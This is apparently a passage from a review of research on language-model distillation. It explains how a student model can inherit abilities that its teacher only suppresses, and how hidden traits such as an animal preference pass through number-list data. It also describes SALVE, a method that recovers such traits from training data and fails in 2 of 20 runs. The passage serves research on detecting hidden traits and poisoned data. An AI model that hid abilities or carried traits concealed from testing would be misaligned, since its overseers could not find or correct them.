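A student that starts close to its teacher's weights matches the teacher better and is easier to verify against it, but it can also keep abilities that the teacher only suppresses. Sharing weights therefore makes sense when the developer trusts the teacher's internals. If the teacher may have hidden abilities, it is better to start the student from fresh weights, though even then the student will copy any fault that shows in the teacher's outputs.

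### Traits that nobody thought to test for

The evidence on language models comes from prompts and attacks that researchers chose. Lee and colleagues report the fastest recovery among several relearning attacks, but another attack might be faster. Researchers would find a model's preference for owls only if they thought to ask about animals, and a harmful trait might appear only in situations that no test includes.

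Hu and colleagues search the training data instead of questioning the student. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the teacher's own system prompt explains the data better than any other prompt. Their method, SALVE, leaves the original model's weights unchanged and learns an artificial prompt, made of numbers instead of words, that makes the data as likely as possible. The model then puts that prompt into words, and SALVE keeps the sentences that best explain the data.

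On number lists from teacher models that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It sometimes recovered a trait from data that had no visible effect on the student. The trait appeared when the researchers changed how they trained the student, for example by updating only the part that represents individual tokens. Data may therefore be unsafe for training one student even if another student trained on it passes its tests. It may also be unsafe if a search finds nothing, since SALVE failed to identify the animal in two of the 20 runs even though the trait was present.
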